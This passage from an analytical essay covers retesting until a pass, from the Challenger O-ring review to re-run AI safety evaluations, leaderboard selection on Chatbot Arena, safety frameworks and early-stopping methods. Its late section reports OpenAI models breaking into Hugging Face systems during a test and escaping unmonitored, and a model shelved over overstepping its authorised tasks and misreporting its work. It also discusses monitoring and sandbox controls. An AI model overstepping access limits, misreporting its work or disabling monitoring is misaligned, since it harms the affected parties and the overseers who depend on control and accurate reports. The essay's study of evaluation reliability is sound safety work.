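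Under either reading, the participants made poor use of past flights, comparing the temperatures of those with O-ring damage but leaving out the undamaged ones. The commission included both, and found damage on three of the twenty flights with O-rings at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data, but the evidence is still much clearer than in the comparison Thiokol and NASA discussed.

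Thiokol sent its approval to Marshall, but more senior NASA officials made the final decision to launch. The commission found that those officials did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continued opposition.

The remedies also depend on whether random error or pressure explains the reversal. A higher bar for the second review would help against random error, but a manager under pressure can argue for lowering it again. Requiring new evidence before reopening a no-go would help in both cases, though pressure can also affect what people count as new. Thiokol's managers did return with an argument that the seals could survive much more damage than they had suffered so far. Someone outside the dispute would have had to decide whether that argument justified a second discussion.

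### When institutions limit retesting

Only the drug factories had a firm limit on retests, which came after inspectors read their records and a judge ruled on the inspectors' findings. A company that profits from a pass has little reason to limit its own attempts, and an outsider who sees only the final pass has no reason to ask about earlier attempts. The limit depended on complete records, which let inspectors see the retesting.

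Even without a rule, cost can partly limit retesting, as it does in drug trials, but only while another attempt stays expensive. Software companies can rerun a test for almost nothing, and they do. They need a limit less when they can undo a release, but a test that is cheap to rerun may come before a release that can't be undone.

Before the accident, NASA had a kind of limit on launches. Marshall had imposed a formal constraint after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, but a manager there regularly waived it. The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA set a policy on who may impose and remove such constraints, and that it record the meetings where launches are decided. Like the FDA procedure, these measures deal more with the grounds for reopening a no-go decision and the record kept afterwards than with the number of reviews.

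Four well-documented cases cannot show how often institutions retest until they pass. Retesting that ends in a harmless mistake rarely leads to a court case or a commission, and an organisation that quietly and successfully limited its retests would leave even less to study.

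## Re-run evaluations and repeated release reviews at AI developers

AI developers can easily repeat most of their safety tests, but they can't fully undo a release once people have used the model. Before a release, a developer runs *evaluations*, which give the model a set of tasks or requests and score what it does. Reviewers then weigh the scores along with other evidence. A second evaluation of the same model usually gives a slightly different score, so a developer could get a pass by luck. The chance of this depends on how much the scores vary and how the developer handles a mixture of passes and failures.

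### Where fresh error enters an evaluation

Some of the variation arises because language models draw each piece of text at random from the likelier candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the software should always take the likeliest candidate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying with the same harmful request. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Flips can still happen at temperature 0 because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, which occasionally changes which candidate ranks as likeliest.

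Small differences can grow when the model is an *agent*, meaning it uses tools and works through many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The highest and lowest scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. With a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points.

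The choice of tasks is another source of error. One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the researchers had drawn 500 new tasks of the same kind for every run, the standard deviation would have been √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. The square of 2.1 is about twice the square of 1.5, so about half of the variance comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. A developer who re-runs the same tasks repeats the error from that choice in every review, so its reviews have a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, twelve monthly reviews gave a 57.1% chance of a mistaken go. This estimate leaves out any flaw shared by all tasks of this type, which would raise the correlation.

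The computer an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same model scored six percentage points higher on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 test with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. On another programming test, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Re-running a test on the same set-up repeats the same error, and changing the set-up between runs adds a new one. Strict limits also make a model look less capable, which is falsely reassuring if the developer is testing for dangerous abilities. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set more suitable limits for version 4.0.

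Many evaluations use another language model as the grader. *Jais 3* (2026) used graders that always chose the most likely output, so that grading would add no random variation. This makes scores more repeatable, but a grader that misjudges a certain kind of answer will misjudge it in every run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one programming agent, in which grading was a minor source of noise. About 60% of the variance in the overall score came from whether the agent's finished work passed automatic checks.

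Expert judgement is the hardest source of variation to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To measure how much such a judgement varies, a second panel would have to assess the same evidence without knowing the first panel's answer, because running the tests again would not show this.

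### Steady averages and unsteady results

Several studies report that scores barely change between runs. In *Jais 3*, almost 90% of results varied by less than one point over three runs, although the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on a test with only 100 questions. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated 155 safety tests three times and found that the overall rate of successful attacks was fairly stable. In 27 of its 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one.

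Individual results can vary widely between runs even when the average score barely changes. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested how well ten models operate particle physics software and repeated the tests five times. The standard deviation of the overall scores was only 1.3 points on average, but results varied between runs for 49 of 280 combinations of model and task. In *AgentLens*, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet half of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In a long office task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same agent earned 19 of 28 points in one run and none in another.

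Lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks, so chance is unlikely to change a release decision based on that average when the evaluation is re-run, unless the score is close to the limit. Chance is much more likely to change the decision if it depends on a few critical scenarios, such as whether an agent ever tries to disable its monitoring.

Running a test only a few times can also make models look more alike than they are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that some models with similar scores on a conventional safety test failed at markedly different rates when the researchers sampled each prompt many times. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that even with a single model, a "lucky" or "unlucky" run could change how a researcher interprets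 the results.

### Any pass or any failure

Suppose a company will release a model only if it behaves unacceptably in less than 4% of test scenarios. One model's true rate is 5% and another's is 3%. If evaluation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single evaluation passes the worse model 15.9% of the time and fails the better one equally often. This is the twelve-review example in different units. The table compares three ways of using several evaluations, assuming their errors are independent.

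| Evaluations | Any pass permits release: worse model released | Any pass permits release: better model blocked | Any failure blocks release: worse model released | Any failure blocks release: better model blocked | Decision on the average: either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 40.4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 57.8% | 1.3% |
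| 12 | 87.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 87.4% | 0.03% |

If one pass is enough for release, running more evaluations makes a company more likely to release the worse model, and if one failure is enough to block release, it makes the company more likely to block the better one. More evaluations reduce both mistakes only if the company combines the results. We therefore can't tell whether running a safety evaluation twelve times is good or bad without knowing how the developer uses the results to decide on release.

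Real tasks give less extreme figures because some are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks on average solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% every time. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be 87.9% and 0.5%. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) measured how often attackers could compromise coding agents. The share of test cases with at least one successful attack rose from 46.0% with one run to 55.0% with four. If every run had an independent 46.0% chance of a successful attack, the share would have risen to 91.5%.

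These examples repeat individual tasks within an evaluation, not the whole evaluation. When a developer tests for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a secure network, one success in many attempts may be enough to show that the ability exists. Giving the model more attempts at each task therefore makes the test more cautious, while re-running the whole evaluation and keeping the most reassuring result makes it less cautious. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as *best-of-N*, in which the tester lets the model try several times and keeps the best attempt. It considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models low.

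Users also make repeated attempts. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 100 tries on average, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples of each request, which it found gave 95% agreement. But three samples would reveal this compliance only 3% of the time. When a single answer is enough to cause harm, the model should fail the test if it complies in any sample.

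### What safety frameworks say about repetition

Many AI developers publish a *safety framework*, which describes how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

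The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

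A Risk Report must describe the evaluations and their results, but the four main sections of the policy don't require Anthropic to count repeated runs or disclose how many there were. "Results" could mean every result, but a company could also report one score per evaluation and reasonably claim to have complied.

The policy does require Anthropic to reconsider some of its go decisions. In each report, Anthropic must discuss relevant internal deployments since the previous report and whether they still look reasonable given new information. This partly corrects the asymmetry in which only a no-go leads to another review, although by then the model is already in use.

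In October 2024, after completing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A longer interval gives a memoryless reviewer fewer chances to approve a harmful step, but successive rounds may cover newer models rather than repeat a review of the same step. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a second assessment if a model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic had to install them and then confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones.

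OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to The Decoder, it combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, and reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards inform the decision to release it. The Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee take part in reviews under the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI could use the rewrite to specify how reviewers should treat a model that fails one evaluation and passes the next.

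*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Stelling et al. found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pauses, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Only four companies described an executive risk officer or a similar role, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not among them. The scores reflect only what companies have written down, so a company with careful but unwritten practices would score badly.

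Stelling and colleagues note that California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could therefore be fined for exceeding a limit on re-runs only if its framework sets one.

### Twenty-seven private models on a leaderboard

The best-documented case of an AI company running many tests and publishing selectively involves popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model there and published only the rating of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard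 for image tasks.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect ratings. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With errors of that size, the highest rating among 27 identical copies would on average be about 22 points too high.

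Arena disputed much of the study. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also argued that luck adds only about 11 points to a rating after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

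The argument over the size of the effect is largely about how much the ratings vary. The highest of 50 normal errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5. In different parts of their paper, Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty. These imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27, much larger than the noise in the experiment with identical copies. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which supports Arena's reply, objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on the variance the researchers chose.

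Luck alone probably adds about 10 to 20 points, depending on how many votes each version has, and that can move a model past several competitors. A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore require real differences between the versions. Choosing the highest-rated version would then partly select for a better model, which Arena considers a good thing.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena did not address the unpublished ratings. If companies can test dozens of versions and publish only the best result, the public loses useful information about their other models. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena has its reputation to defend.

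Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every rating permanently and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. Arena instead promised to label a released model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. New votes correct the rating because the company did not use them to choose the model.

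A safety reviewer could apply the same idea before release. After any series of reviews ending in a pass, the company would hold one confirmation review with new tests and treat its result as final. In the twelve-review example, a harmful step reaches the confirmation review 87.4% of the time and then has a 15.9% chance of passing it, so the chance of mistaken approval falls to 13.9%. A step worth +1 gets through 84.1% of the time. The confirmation has to come before release because later evidence can correct a rating but cannot undo harm.

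### Decisions that developers reopened in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all set to refuse fewer hacking-related requests. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later account.

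OpenAI changed its safeguards in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes new monitoring of models' output during training, which is mandatory for the most capable models and increases the computing needed by about 20%. OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company tightened its *sandboxes*, the isolated environments where models run, and restricted network access and permissions.

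Monitoring may have raised the run's true value, so the decision to restart was not just a repeat estimate of the same value. Monitoring also makes a decision to proceed less final, because the company is more likely to notice a problem and stop the run before it does much damage. As with any retest after a fix, the case for restarting depends on independent evidence that the safeguards work, such as trials in which models tried to get past the old and new controls.

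OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which left a later review possible. The company was concerned about whether the model stays within its authorised tasks and how it reports on its work. If OpenAI retrains the model to correct these faults, a later review will concern a different system. If it adds monitoring or limits what the model can access, the model will be the same but the release under review will have changed. If the same model under the same safeguards passes a second evaluation, the September result should count in full alongside the new one. If OpenAI announced a release without saying which of these had happened, outsiders could not judge how much the new pass means.

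Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Repairing the environments or their isolation would have made it safer to resume using them, but waiting alone would have given Anthropic no new reason to do so.

Outsiders can see when a company announces a pause and when it restarts, but they do not know how many internal reviews took place in between, what estimate each review produced, or what threshold the company set for approval. Public pauses are an unrepresentative sample because many follow incidents that were already in the news, while an internal committee's refusal of a training run may never become public if it is reversed within days. The known cases therefore do not show how often AI developers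 repeat reviews until they pass, or that any of these three decisions was a mistake.

### Evaluations that decide when to stop

Mostly to save money, researchers have developed methods that stop an evaluation early without favouring a pass. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released one called optstop. As Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop*, optstop calculates a range of plausible values for the model's score as results arrive, and stops when the range is narrow enough, which in his main experiments meant about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. It uses a second rule for when more data would hardly narrow the range.

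Pilditch tried optstop on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. He compared each shortened evaluation with the complete version of the same run, so differences between separate runs did not affect this figure.

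Stopping when the estimate is precise is much safer than stopping when it is favourable, because a precise estimate can just as well be unfavourable. But in tests with yes-or-no results, the uncertainty range is narrower when nearly all the results are the same, so a lucky start without failures leads to an early stop. A model that misbehaves in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of showing no misbehaviour in the first 100 attempts, and a 5% chance of showing none in the first 300.

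Optstop has a safeguard against this. When the score is below 1%, it treats the range as five times as wide as it is, so testing continues for longer. Because the safeguard applies only near zero, a model that rarely does harm gets the extra testing if testers count each harmful action as a success, but not if they count each safe response as one, since it then scores above 99%. None of the nine evaluations triggered the safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

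Optstop also assumes that results within a group are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the questions come in random order. If the easy questions came first, stopping early would give too high a score. The software that optstop works with can shuffle the questions, but doesn't do so by default.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on cheaper evaluation and covers other stopping rules. Some rules stop testing once it is clear which of two models is better. Others accept or reject a model, pass uncertain cases to a more expensive grader, or decline to decide. Anytime-valid methods, like the tests based on e-values, allow a check after every result. Ling et al. stress that early stopping is reliable only under a valid sequential rule, and that other people need complete logs to reproduce the result.

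Such a rule saves more testing when the model is further from the limit. Suppose again that the limit is 4% unacceptable behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios, a few dozen scenarios are enough to show clearly that it is over the limit. If it misbehaves in 5%, a tester needs about 1,800 for an ordinary 95% confidence interval to exclude 4%. A model this close to the limit is also the most likely to change from fail to pass when the developer reruns a short test.

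All these methods control the error within one evaluation. A company that used optstop twelve times on the same questions would get twelve similar scores, because the method limits how much chance in the model's answers affects the score. Any error in the questions, the grader or the set-up would still affect all twelve. If the reviewers still rejected the release eleven times and approved it once, the difference would most likely have come from their own judgement, which optstop does not measure.
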